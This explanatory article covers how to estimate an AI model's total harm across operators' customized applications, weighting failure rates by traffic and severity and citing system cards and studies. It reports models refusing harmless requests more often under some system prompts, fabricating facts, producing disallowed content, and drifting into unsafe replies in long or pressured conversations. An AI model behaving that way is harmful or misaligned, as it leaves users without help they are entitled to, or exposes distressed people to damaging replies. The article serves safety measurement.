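# Estimating the total harm of an AI model across its many customized applications

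## What is a customized AI application, and why test more than the default?

A customized AI application is a product that a business or person builds on an AI model that another company trained. The company that trains the model and offers it to others, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is the provider, and the business or person who builds on it is the operator. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "operator" in the same way. Operators develop on Anthropic's platform, and users interact with what the operators have built.

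One model can run thousands of these applications at once. Published safety tests mostly measure the model on its own or inside the provider's own product. An operator's instructions can change how the model behaves, so these tests may not be enough to estimate the harm it does across all its applications.

### Two applications on one model

For example, a bank that wants a support assistant pays a provider for access to a model through an API, which lets one company's software send text to another's. Before a customer types anything, the bank's software sends the model a set of standing instructions called a system prompt. The prompt might tell the model to answer questions about cards and fees, decline to give investment advice, and pass disputes to staff. The bank also attaches its fee schedule and gives the model a tool that checks whether a card is blocked.

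A second operator buys access to the same model and writes a system prompt telling it to play a smuggler captain in a fantasy port, stay in character and keep the plot moving. This application has a store of earlier chapters instead of a fee schedule and a card tool.

Each of these is a configuration, meaning one setup of the model with its system prompt, tools, documents and settings. The default configuration is the model as the provider offers it, without any operator's customization. A configuration's traffic is how much it is used in a period, usually counted in conversations.

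Now suppose a user of each application writes that they would rather not wake up tomorrow. In the bank's chat, the message comes in the middle of a question about an overdraft, and a good reply is short and kind and points to a helpline. In the fantasy port, the same sentence may be only dialogue, or the user may mean it and be speaking through a character, and the operator's instructions push the model to answer as the captain. A failure is a response or action that meets a stated definition of harmful or forbidden behavior. Whether one occurs here may depend on the operator's text as much as on the user's. The failure rate is the share of a configuration's traffic in which a failure occurs. Because failures are rare, a rate per 100,000 conversations is easier to read than a percentage.

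### What operators write

Operators rarely publish their system prompts, so much of the evidence about them comes from leaks. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) merged four community collections into a corpus of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and classified each block of text by function. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and protocols, such as which functions the model may call and in what format. Another 12% dealt with formatting and style, and about 5% with safety policy. Among the most forceful lines, those with markers such as NEVER or MUST NOT, 639 concerned tools and 56 concerned harmful content.

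These figures are rough. In a check of 48 blocks, the classifier labeled 35 correctly, including only four of the six it had marked as safety policy. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 210 of the 407 files, so the corpus describes AI companies' own products far better than it does banks. As Patsakis and colleagues point out, a single sentence can be decisive, so instructions that make up 5% of the words may not have 5% of the influence. Still, the corpus makes it plausible that many operators spend most of their effort on getting the product to work. How the application handles a distressed customer would then depend largely on the model's training, plus any side effects of the other instructions.

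The provider's own chat product runs with a system prompt that operators who connect through the API do not get automatically. The prompt that Anthropic publishes for its model Claude Fable 5.1 contains child-safety rules, including a flat ban on romantic or sexual content that involves minors. In five published Anthropic prompts that Patsakis and colleagues could match with leaked versions, safety policy averaged 34.5% of the words. The leaked versions were more than six times as long, mostly because of tool instructions, and safety policy made up 8.9% of them.

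### How much the configuration matters

Anthropic measured part of the difference customization makes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. A system card is a document of test results that a provider releases alongside a model. This one covers the model on the API with no system prompt and on the consumer service claude.ai with a near-final version of that product's prompt. Testers gave the model clearly harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. It failed to give a harmless response 5.33% of the time on the API and 0.47% of the time on claude.ai, a reduction by a factor of about eleven with no change to the model. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%.

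Both of these setups come from the provider and neither includes an operator's customization, so either could be called the "default configuration". Anyone who quotes a default rate needs to say which one they mean, because the choice can change which model looks safer. Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless rate of the five Claude models compared on the bare API, but on claude.ai its rate was within 0.01 percentage points of the highest.

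The 5.33% is a benchmark failure rate, meaning the share of a fixed set of test questions that produces a failure. It does not imply 5,330 failures per 100,000 real conversations, because every request in that test was harmful, while Askell and Carlsmith describe the vast majority of Claude's interactions as everyday tasks such as coding and writing. Anthropic also graded strictly, flagging many responses that discouraged drug use but gave too much procedural detail. It ran the test without the extra safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time probes that detect misuse.

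Long conversations show wider gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the share of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm that each model handled appropriately from start to finish:

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
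| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |

The margins of error are wide, and the system prompt may not explain the whole gap. For Opus 5, the API figure pools runs with and without thinking mode, while the claude.ai figure includes only runs with thinking. But all four models improve by more than 20 points, and Fable 5 goes from the lowest score to the highest.

Some of this improvement comes from deliberate fixes. When Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm somewhat worse than earlier models, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the claude.ai system prompt. That update applies only to claude.ai, so it doesn't help the bank's or the captain's customers unless those operators write something similar. Anthropic urges developers on the API to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress, which in effect makes operators responsible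 for some of the finished product's safety.

Testing the bare model is still useful. In an account of its work on user well-being, Anthropic explains that it runs such evaluations without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's "underlying tendencies". That makes sense for comparing one model with its successor, but users only encounter those tendencies through some configuration.

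### What a system prompt changes

A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognizing them, or it may have become more likely to refuse any request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tried to separate these two effects. They wrote 72 system prompts, each stressing one of eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They expressed each priority at three levels of explicitness, with three wordings at each level. They then tested 13 models, keeping each model's test requests the same while changing the system prompt.

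For each model and type of prompt they recorded *H*, the share of unsafe requests that the model refused, and *F*, the share of safe requests that it refused. Signal detection theory, a method with a long history in psychology, turns this pair of numbers into two others:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discriminability, *d′*, is high when a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones. The response criterion, *c*, falls when a model refuses more of both kinds of request.

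System prompts mainly changed *c*, which is lower when a model refuses more readily. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusal, and it was lower under the refusal prompts for all 13 models. Discriminability (*d′*) changed much less, averaging 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. After allowing for the other factors, prompt type accounted for about 29% of the remaining variation in *c* and 8% in *d′*. More explicit prompts made models more likely to refuse but did not reliably improve discriminability.

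If *d′* stays at the study's average of about 2.37 and *c* falls from 0.553 to 0.302, the operator gets fewer harmful answers but more unhelpful ones. By the formulas above, the refusal rate rises from about 74% to 81% for unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% for safe requests.

Discriminability, or how well a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, depended overwhelmingly on which model was tested. A test of the default therefore probably gives some idea of a model's discriminability under other prompts too. It is a much poorer guide to how readily the model will refuse once an operator's instructions are in place, and a change in that readiness is enough to change the failure rate.

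This pattern is less certain to hold in real applications, and Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether it does. The study tested its three most capable models on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the other ten. A small language model labeled the responses, and the one human rater who checked a sample agreed with it on 72 of 105. Most important for the bank and the captain, every prompt stated a single safety-related priority in a sentence or a few. None asked the model to play a character or put two lines about safety below pages of tool instructions.

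The changes can be much larger. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found that adding one instruction raised the rate of unsafe choices in four models from 0% to between 91% and 98%, in scenarios where the record shown to the model already contained unsafe actions.

### Testing the whole application

The system prompt is only one part of a configuration. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at Singapore's government technology agency, argues that safety testing has concentrated on base models, while operators add retrieval systems (which fetch documents for the model to read), filters and further training. It cites earlier work in which adding retrieval, slightly altering the system prompt, or further training on harmless data made a model less safe. It recommends testing the finished application as a black box. The tester sends messages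 a user might send and grades the responses, without looking at the parts inside.

Goh and colleagues piloted this on two public-facing chatbots, using 1,600 basic test prompts and 33,600 harder variants. The chatbots responded notably differently, which they attributed to differences in configuration and context. They do not report the scores, so the pilot supports the direction of the argument but does not show how large the differences were.

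Their framework also highlights that operators define failure differently, which complicates adding up results across applications. A maker of aerospace parts may worry far more about wrong technical answers than about hateful content, while the operator of a companion chatbot may have the opposite priorities. The operator of a refund bot may count even a kind and sensible answer about self-harm as a failure, because it wants the bot to stay out of the subject. Each standard can be reasonable for its own product, but adding failure rates measured against different standards doesn't produce a meaningful total, so all configurations need to be tested against the same definition of failure.

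### Which rate answers which question

Once evaluators have a common definition and a failure rate for each of many configurations, they can summarize the results as one number in several ways.

The default's rate is the failure rate of the default configuration alone, which is the model as the provider itself offers it. People choosing between two models or using only the provider's own product may want this number, but the bank's customers learn little from it.

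The unweighted mean is the average failure rate when every configuration counts equally. It is the failure rate to expect from an application picked at random from the list, which is useful to a regulator assessing how well operators configure a model. But it can badly overstate or understate harm, because a student's abandoned homework helper affects the average as much as a character with millions of users.

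The traffic-weighted rate counts each configuration in proportion to its traffic. It is the probability that a conversation picked at random from everything the model handled in a month contains a failure. If the captain has far more conversations than the bank, the captain's failure rate will dominate the result. Multiplying the traffic-weighted rate by total traffic gives the expected number of failures, so an estimate for the whole population of users has to be based on it. Anthropic publishes benchmark results for its defaults when it releases a model, but no provider appears to have published a traffic-weighted rate that covers all of its operators' configurations.

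## How do failure rates and traffic add up to a total?

To estimate how much harm a model does in a month, an evaluator can multiply each configuration's traffic by its failure rate and by the severity of its failures, then add up the results:

total harm = Σ *nᵢ* × *pᵢ* × *sᵢ*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of conversations that configuration *i* handles in the month, *pᵢ* is its failure rate, and *sᵢ* is its severity, a weight for the average damage per failure. The sign Σ means a sum over all configurations. If every severity is 1, the sum is the expected number of failures.

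*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) gives the simplest case. A model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, will produce one harmful output a day on average. If the queries fail independently, about 37% of days will have no harmful output, and some will have two or three.

The expected total doesn't depend on whether failures are independent. A faulty update to one application could cause a hundred failures in an afternoon and then none for weeks. Such clusters make any single month's total harder to predict, but they don't change the expected total as long as the failure rates account for them.

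Nobody is likely to measure thousands of configurations one by one. Evaluators can instead sort them into groups and use a grouped form of the same sum:

failures in a group = number of operators × mean traffic per operator × the group's traffic-weighted rate

This assumes one configuration per operator. If operators run several, the evaluator should count configurations instead. The first two factors multiply to the group's total traffic, so the third, the failure rate, should be an average weighted by traffic. Suppose a group of forty applications handles 20 million conversations. Ten of them handle 16 million at 3 failures per 100,000, and the other thirty handle 4 million at 8 per 100,000. The group has 480 + 320 = 800 failures, a traffic-weighted rate of 4 per 100,000. An evaluator who gave all forty applications equal weight would get a rate of 6.75 per 100,000 and predict 1,350 failures.

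### One month of traffic

The following figures are invented. They describe a model that handles 100 million conversations in a month, with every failure counted as equally severe.

| Group | Conversations | Failures per 100,000 | Expected failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default configuration | 60 million | 1 | 600 | 15% |
| One companion app | 5 million | 20 | 1,000 | 26% |
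| Forty mid-size apps | 20 million | 4 | 800 | 21% |
| 20,000 small deployments | 15 million (750 each) | 10 | 1,500 | 38% |
| Total | 100 million | 3.9 | 3,900 | 100% |

An evaluator who tests only the default configuration finds 1 failure per 100,000 conversations, applies that rate to all 100 million conversations, and predicts 1,000 failures. That is about a quarter of the real total, because the default configuration has 60% of the traffic but only 15% of the failures.

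Testing every configuration and taking the unweighted mean overestimates the total instead. Of the 20,042 configurations, 20,000 are small deployments, so the mean of 9.99 per 100,000 is almost exactly their rate. Applying that mean to all the traffic gives about 10,000 failures, more than two and a half times the real number.

Together, the small deployments produce the most failures here, but a typical one has 0.075 failures a month, or about one every thirteen months, so its operator might never see a failure.

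### Why the two averages differ

The gap between the unweighted mean and the traffic-weighted rate has an exact formula:

traffic-weighted rate = *p̄* + Cov(*n*, *p*) / *n̄*

In this formula, *p̄* is the unweighted mean failure rate and *n̄* is the mean traffic per configuration. Cov(*n*, *p*), the covariance of traffic and failure rate, is positive when configurations with more traffic tend to have higher failure rates and negative when they tend to have lower ones.

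The derivation takes three steps:

1. The traffic-weighted rate is Σ*nᵢpᵢ* / Σ*nᵢ*. Dividing the top and bottom by the number of configurations turns it into the average of *n* × *p*, divided by *n̄*.
2. The covariance is the average of (*n* − *n̄*)(*p* − *p̄*). Multiplied out, this equals the average of *n* × *p*, minus *n̄* × *p̄*. So the average of *n* × *p* is *n̄* × *p̄* + Cov(*n*, *p*).
3. Dividing that by *n̄* leaves *p̄* + Cov(*n*, *p*) / *n̄*.

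In the example, mean traffic is about 4,990 conversations and the covariance is about −30,400, with failure rates in failures per 100,000. Dividing the covariance by mean traffic gives −6.09, and 9.99 − 6.09 = 3.9.

The sign shows whether the unweighted mean is too high or too low. In this month the busiest configuration is also the safest, so the unweighted mean is too high. If the default and the companion app swapped traffic, with 60 million conversations going to the companion app, the traffic-weighted rate would rise to 14.35 per 100,000. The unweighted mean would stay at 9.99, which would be too low.

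Even a weak relationship between traffic and failure rate can produce a large gap. The last term of the formula also equals the correlation between traffic and failure rate, times the standard deviation of the failure rates, times the standard deviation of traffic as a multiple of its mean. In the example, these three factors are −0.251, 0.284 and 85.3. The correlation is modest and the failure rates hardly vary, since nearly all configurations are at 10, but traffic is so uneven that the product is still about −6.1. An evaluator who finds only a weak correlation therefore can't conclude that weighting by traffic is unnecessary.

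Sampling more configurations at random and weighting them equally makes the estimate of *p̄* more precise, but it still leaves out the covariance term. Estimating that term requires some information about traffic.

### Adding severity

So far a rude reply and a reply that encourages suicide count the same. Suppose failures in the companion app are mostly bad answers to people in distress, and evaluators give them a severity of 5. The mid-size apps include medical and financial assistants, so their failures get a 2. Failures in the remaining apps get a 1.

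| Group | Expected failures | Severity | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One companion app | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Forty mid-size apps | 800 | 2 | 1,600 |
| 20,000 small deployments | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Default configuration | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Total | 3,900 | | 8,700 |

The small deployments fall from first place to third, and the companion app now accounts for more than half of the total. The 8,700 now means that the month's failures were together as bad as 8,700 failures of severity 1, not that 8,700 failures occurred.

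Severity weights are judgments, and reasonable people will disagree about them, but the ranking can stay the same even when the weights differ widely. The companion app outranks the small deployments whenever its severity is more than 1.5 times theirs, so evaluators who disagree over whether the app's severity should be 3 or 10 will still agree on which group does more harm. They would need to reconsider the ranking if many small deployments turned out to be, say, tools for fraud. At an average severity of 4, the small deployments would total 6,000 and return to the top.

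One configuration can also fail in several ways, each with its own severity. The evaluator then needs a failure rate for each category. They multiply each rate by its category's severity, add up the results, and multiply the sum by the configuration's traffic.

Severity weights matter a great deal because common failures can outweigh rare ones in the total. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking failed in ChatGPT across 20 categories. It fabricated facts in 322.3 of every 100,000 replies. The rates for all eleven categories of disallowed content, which include harassment, extremism and sexual content involving minors, add up to 311.5. The rate for self-harm was 3.7. If all failures were equally severe, a total over these categories would mostly reflect honesty and reflect self-harm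 very little. Each self-harm failure would need to be about 87 times as severe as a fabricated fact for the two categories to contribute equally.

Multiplying by severity also assumes that two failures do twice the damage of one, which is not true of every harm.

### Matching the rate to real use

Weighting tests by use is an old idea in software reliability engineering, which estimates how often a program will fail in the hands of its users. Engineers in that field list everything a system does and how often it does each thing, and they call the list an operational profile. John Musa published a paper on the method in 1993. Slides by Musa (1999) illustrate it with a phone system called Fone Follower:

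| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |

The shares of all operations sum to 1. Fax calls make up 15% of operations, so if one in a thousand failed, they would contribute 0.15 × 0.001, or 15 failures per 100,000 operations. Multiplying a configuration's share of traffic by its failure rate gives its contribution in the same way.

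StickyMinds' *More reliable software faster and cheaper*, an article on the method, describes "supersystems", which combine a base product with other systems and are the field's counterpart to customized applications. Customers judge the base product by the reliability of the whole combination. A bank's customers likewise judge the whole assistant and may not know which model it uses.

An AI provider needs a profile with two levels, though. One level is how traffic divides among configurations, and the other is how requests divide within each configuration. The second level determines the failure rate:

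*pᵢ* = Σ *qᵢ*(*x*) × *fᵢ*(*x*)

The sum now runs over types of conversation *x*. The share of configuration *i*'s conversations that are of type *x* is *qᵢ*(*x*), and the chance that the configuration fails in one of them is *fᵢ*(*x*). Suppose the bank's assistant and the role-play captain both mishandle 2% of conversations with a suicidal user. If such users appear in one of every 200 of the captain's conversations, the captain fails this way 10 times per 100,000 conversations. If they appear in one of every 20,000 of the bank's, the bank's assistant fails this way 0.1 times per 100,000. The captain fails this way a hundred times as often per conversation, although both handle these users equally well.

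An evaluator can't simply insert a benchmark failure rate into the formula, because it uses the test writers' mix of requests in place of *qᵢ*. Williams and colleagues give both kinds of rate for GPT-5.4. The benchmark they use, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave.

| Category | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use | Benchmark failure rate |
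|---|---|---|
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% |

An evaluator who used the benchmark rates would overestimate failures by a factor of more than 1,200 for violence and about 61 for sexual content. For non-violent wrongdoing, the benchmark predicts no failures, although the model did fail in real use, so no single conversion factor could correct all three estimates.

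Williams and colleagues also tried a separate conversion for each category. They fitted a line on logarithmic scales relating benchmark rates to real-use rates for three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's real-use rate. The prediction for violence was close, at 12.1 per 100,000 against a real rate of 13.7. The predictions were much too low for sexual content (53.9 against 110.2) and non-violent wrongdoing (0.7 against 11.4). Three models are very few for fitting a line, so more data might improve the conversions.

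Their real-use rates come from ChatGPT conversations of users who let OpenAI use their data, and exclude API traffic, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so they belong in the default row of the worked example. An evaluator who copied them into the other rows would assume that the companion app's users ask for the same things as ChatGPT's users, and that the app's system prompt makes no difference.

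Failure rates borrowed from another population's conversations may be tolerable when two applications serve similar purposes, and badly wrong when one is a chatbot and the other an agent. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. Failure rates on these old conversations were typically within about a factor of three of the rates in current ChatGPT use, which may be close enough for a rough total. But for six categories connected to agentic work, where the model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat contains little work of that kind.

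Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query in ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. A test set can therefore cover the right topics in the right proportions and still give the wrong failure rate if real users phrase their queries differently.

### Messages, conversations, users or tokens?

Traffic and failure rate have to be in the same unit, because multiplying a number of conversations by a failure rate per message doesn't give a count of failures. Even when the units match, the choice between messages and conversations changes how much weight each application gets in the total.

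Suppose conversations average 40 messages in the companion app and 5 everywhere else. The app has 5% of the month's conversations but about 30% of its messages. Its share of the failures may also change, because a conversation with three harmful replies from the model counts as one failure if we count conversations and three if we count messages.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates both as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages. About 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The message figure is lower even though its definition is broader, probably in part because a single message is enough to count a user for the week, while all of that user's other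 messages add to the message total. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages.

A small percentage of a large population is still many people. Platformer calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users comes to 1.2 million. OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Its later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), does not update them.

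These numbers count users' apparent states rather than the model's failures, and most of those users may have received a good answer. To estimate failures, an evaluator would also need to know how often the model responds badly to people in each state. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reports that its updates cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by an estimated 65%, but it does not give the rate before or after. It also reports that an updated GPT-5 met the standards 91% of the time on a benchmark of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on this topic. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people to get 108,000 failures a week would be a mistake, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it cautions that error rates on such tests do not represent average use.

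Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies. OpenAI's figure for messages with suicidal signs is 0.05%, or 50 per 100,000. The ratio of the two, about 7%, is not a valid estimate of the share of such messages that the model mishandles. The figures come from different periods and different parts of the traffic, and a reply can count as a self-harm failure even when the user's message showed no suicidal signs.

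Conversations also differ in length, and longer ones offer more chances to fail. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, tested ten models as AI companions. They built 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a companion character and a scenario designed to draw out one kind of harm. Another model played the user and applied pressure, while the model under test saw only the character description and the dialogue. They ran every setting at four lengths, where a turn is one exchange between user and companion:

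| Length of dialogue | Average share of dialogues that became unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 turn | 9.80% |
| 3 turns | 19.71% |
| 5 turns | 25.08% |
| 7 turns | 28.14% |

In about 84% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues, the model's first reply was safe, so a test that stops after one reply would have missed these failures.

Six of the seven replies come after the first, so 84% of first failures could fall there even if the model were no more likely to fail late than early. A 4.6% chance of failure at every reply would produce both the 28% total and the 16% share for the first reply. Liao and colleagues' more detailed figures don't fit a constant chance, but they don't show a steady rise either. About 40% of first failures came in the second and third replies, and only 16% in the sixth and seventh.

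An evaluator also cannot get the seven-turn rate by scaling up the one-turn rate. Multiplying 9.80% by seven gives 69%, and treating the seven replies as independent chances gives 51%, both far above the measured 28%. This may be partly because the simulated user applies more pressure when it has only one message, and partly because some settings are easy for a model to handle at any length. An evaluator therefore has to measure the rate per conversation on conversations of realistic length. These percentages come from synthetic benchmark dialogues that deliberately pressure the model, so the formula should not use them as the failure rate of a real companion app.

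Real conversations can also run far beyond seven turns. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. The model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A failure rate per message measured in short tests would be too low for an application whose users talk for hours.

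For some harms, even a conversation is too small a unit, and the natural rate is failures per user over a period. In its 2026 post, OpenAI describes cases where one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks harmless unless the reader knows about the first. An evaluator who grades only the later conversation would record no failure. Emotional dependence on an AI companion can also build up over months without any one conversation that a grader would flag.

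Users are harder to add up than conversations. The same person may ask the bank's assistant about fees in the morning and role-play with the captain at night, and summing users over configurations counts that person twice. The operators may also be unable to tell that the two accounts belong to one person. Even an accurate total reveals little about how failures are distributed among users, since ten failures could affect ten people or one person ten times.

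Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. Providers commonly charge operators by the token, so token counts may be the most readily available measure of traffic. But they give too much weight to applications with long conversations. Suppose the bank and the captain each use a billion tokens. At 2,000 tokens per conversation, the bank has 500,000 conversations, and at 40,000 tokens per conversation, the captain has 25,000. If their failure rates are 2 and 20 per 100,000 conversations, they have 10 and 5 expected failures, for a combined rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. Weighting the two rates by tokens instead gives 11. An evaluator who has only token counts should first divide each configuration's tokens by its average conversation length.

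## How is traffic spread over configurations, and who can see it?

The weighted sum requires a conversation count for every configuration, and no provider appears to publish these counts. Most public figures measure customer spending, some count tokens, and a few count messages. They consistently show that use is very uneven. Estimating traffic per configuration from these figures takes several more steps, and each step can change which application looks largest.

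### What customers spend

Ramp can see what the businesses on its corporate spending platform buy. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found that the top 1% of customers bring in 80% of enterprise revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) also reports about 80%. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*, that share has held steady even as more businesses start paying for AI, and Kharazian calls it a concentration risk "unseen in any other software category we track".

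Company size alone probably doesn't explain this. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in July 2026, the median business in the top 1% spent $7,400 per employee on AI, about 600 times the $11.95 per employee spent by the median firm. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, and a firm that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud may appear in them as a customer of Amazon.

A more direct source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to prepare for selling shares to the public. In *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, McEachran (2026) reports from the filing that two customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025. From January to September 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the five largest together accounted for about 25%, roughly the combined share of those two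 customers in 2025.

Anthropic did not name any of them. US accounting rules require a public company to report when a customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, but not to identify that customer. Below 10%, an outsider can only put bounds on a customer's share. For example, if five customers together bring in 25% of revenue, the largest brings in at least 5%.

In August 2025 VentureBeat reported that two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, brought Anthropic about $1.2 billion. The article gives Anthropic's revenue as $4 billion in one sentence and $5 billion in another, so the tools' share is either 30% or 24%. The lower figure matches the combined share of the two unnamed customers, at 12% each. But the identity of those customers is unconfirmed, and *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) describes the names Cursor and GitHub Copilot as a guess by some investors.

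Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 also divides customers by size. The first three columns below come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst profile of the company, and cover the twelve months to September 30, 2026. The last column is calculated from those three.

| Revenue from the customer | Customers | Share of revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | over 11,900 | 74% | about $2.2 million |
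| Less than $100,000 | about 40 million | 26% | about $230 |

About 0.03% of Anthropic's customers bring in 74% of its revenue. This isn't directly comparable to Ramp's figure of 80% from the top 1%, because Ramp counts businesses, while Anthropic's 40 million smaller customers are probably mostly individuals who pay for the Claude app. A Claude Pro subscription costs $240 a year, which is close to the average in the table. These individuals use something near the default configuration, so the other 26% of revenue doesn't measure how much traffic goes to small deployments.

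### From dollars to conversations

Revenue is a rough measure of Anthropic's traffic because most of it comes from customers who pay by use rather than a flat fee. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts usage-based fees at about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. A customer who spends more has usually used more tokens, but how many more depends on the price.

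Sacra lists the prices of three current Claude models. The cheapest, Sonnet 5.5, costs $2 per million tokens that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes. Fable 5.1 costs five times as much for both. Suppose the bank runs its assistant on Sonnet and the role-play operator runs the captain on Fable. Each spends $100,000 a month, 80% of the tokens are ones the model reads, and conversations have the same lengths as in the earlier token example:

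| | Bank | Captain |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $3.60 | $18 |
| Tokens for $100,000 | 27.8 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Tokens per conversation | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Conversations | 13.9 million | 139,000 |

The two operators pay the same bill, but the bank has a hundred times as many conversations because its price is one-fifth of the other operator's and its conversations are one-twentieth as long (5 × 20 = 100).

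Discounts further complicate converting revenue to tokens. Anthropic charges less for input it has processed before, and for batches of work that don't need an immediate answer. Kahn reports that the company also offers cheaper tokens to enterprises that commit to minimum spending over several years. If the largest customers get the largest discounts, their share of revenue understates their share of tokens.

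Prices also change over time. According to Fortune, the average price that American businesses pay fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents. At those prices, a customer whose monthly bill stayed the same would now be using about 70% more tokens. An evaluator who used spring bills to estimate autumn traffic would miss that growth.

Revenue per customer usually covers everything the provider sells, so an evaluator who wants to estimate the harm done by one model first has to split each customer's spending by model. That split can change within weeks. Kharazian reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol received 45% of tokens, down from a peak of 53% in August. Some businesses had set company-wide defaults that steer employees to cheaper models.

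### What token counts leave open

*The state of enterprise AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that by late 2025, more than 9,000 organizations had each processed over 10 billion tokens through OpenAI's API, and nearly 200 of them had each processed over 1 trillion. OpenAI has not published any customer's share of its revenue.

These counts don't establish how widely use is spread over OpenAI's customers, although PYMNTS takes them as a sign that it is spread widely. If the top group has 200 organizations, the group below has 8,800. The top 200 processed at least 200 trillion tokens between them. The other 8,800 processed between 88 trillion, if each barely passed 10 billion, and 8,800 trillion, if each came just short of 1 trillion. The top 200 could therefore account for as little as 2% of the combined total or, if some of them are far above 1 trillion, nearly all of it. The counts are also running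 totals, so they don't show how much anyone used in a particular month.

Agents make it harder to convert tokens to conversations. Sacra describes a biology project in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours. At 2,000 tokens per conversation, that equals 105,000 conversations with the bank's assistant. An evaluator could count the project as one conversation or as 950, but either way it would be a tiny share of conversations and a large share of tokens. Such work is no longer niche. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the company's agent, Codex, produced 64% of the combined output tokens of Codex and ChatGPT among enterprise customers in June 2026.

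The same customers can look much more unequal in one unit than in another. In OpenAI's 2025 report, firms at the 95th percentile of use sent about twice as many messages per seat as the median firm. In June 2026, the top 10% of firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. The dates and cutoffs differ, and the token gap was only 2.6 times in January, so much of the difference is real growth. But the unit also matters, because a user who gives an agent a day's work in one message adds many tokens but only one message. *Enterprise signals* reports a similar split among industries, with professional and scientific services leading in API use per customer and manufacturing leading in ChatGPT use.

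Counting tokens can also make one kind of use look dominant. In December 2025, OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many providers, published a study of 100 trillion tokens with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Role-play made up about half of the tokens that went to models with openly available weights, but probably a smaller share of conversations, because role-play conversations tend to be long. The study also includes a month when total tool use on the platform jumped largely because of one big account, so treating that month as typical would mistake one customer's project for a general trend.

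### From customers to configurations

The discussion so far has been about customers, but one customer can have many configurations. According to OpenAI, the Spanish bank BBVA regularly uses more than 4,000 custom GPTs. Each is a version of ChatGPT set up with particular instructions, documents and actions, so each is a separate configuration. A table of OpenAI's revenue by customer would combine them all into a single line for BBVA.

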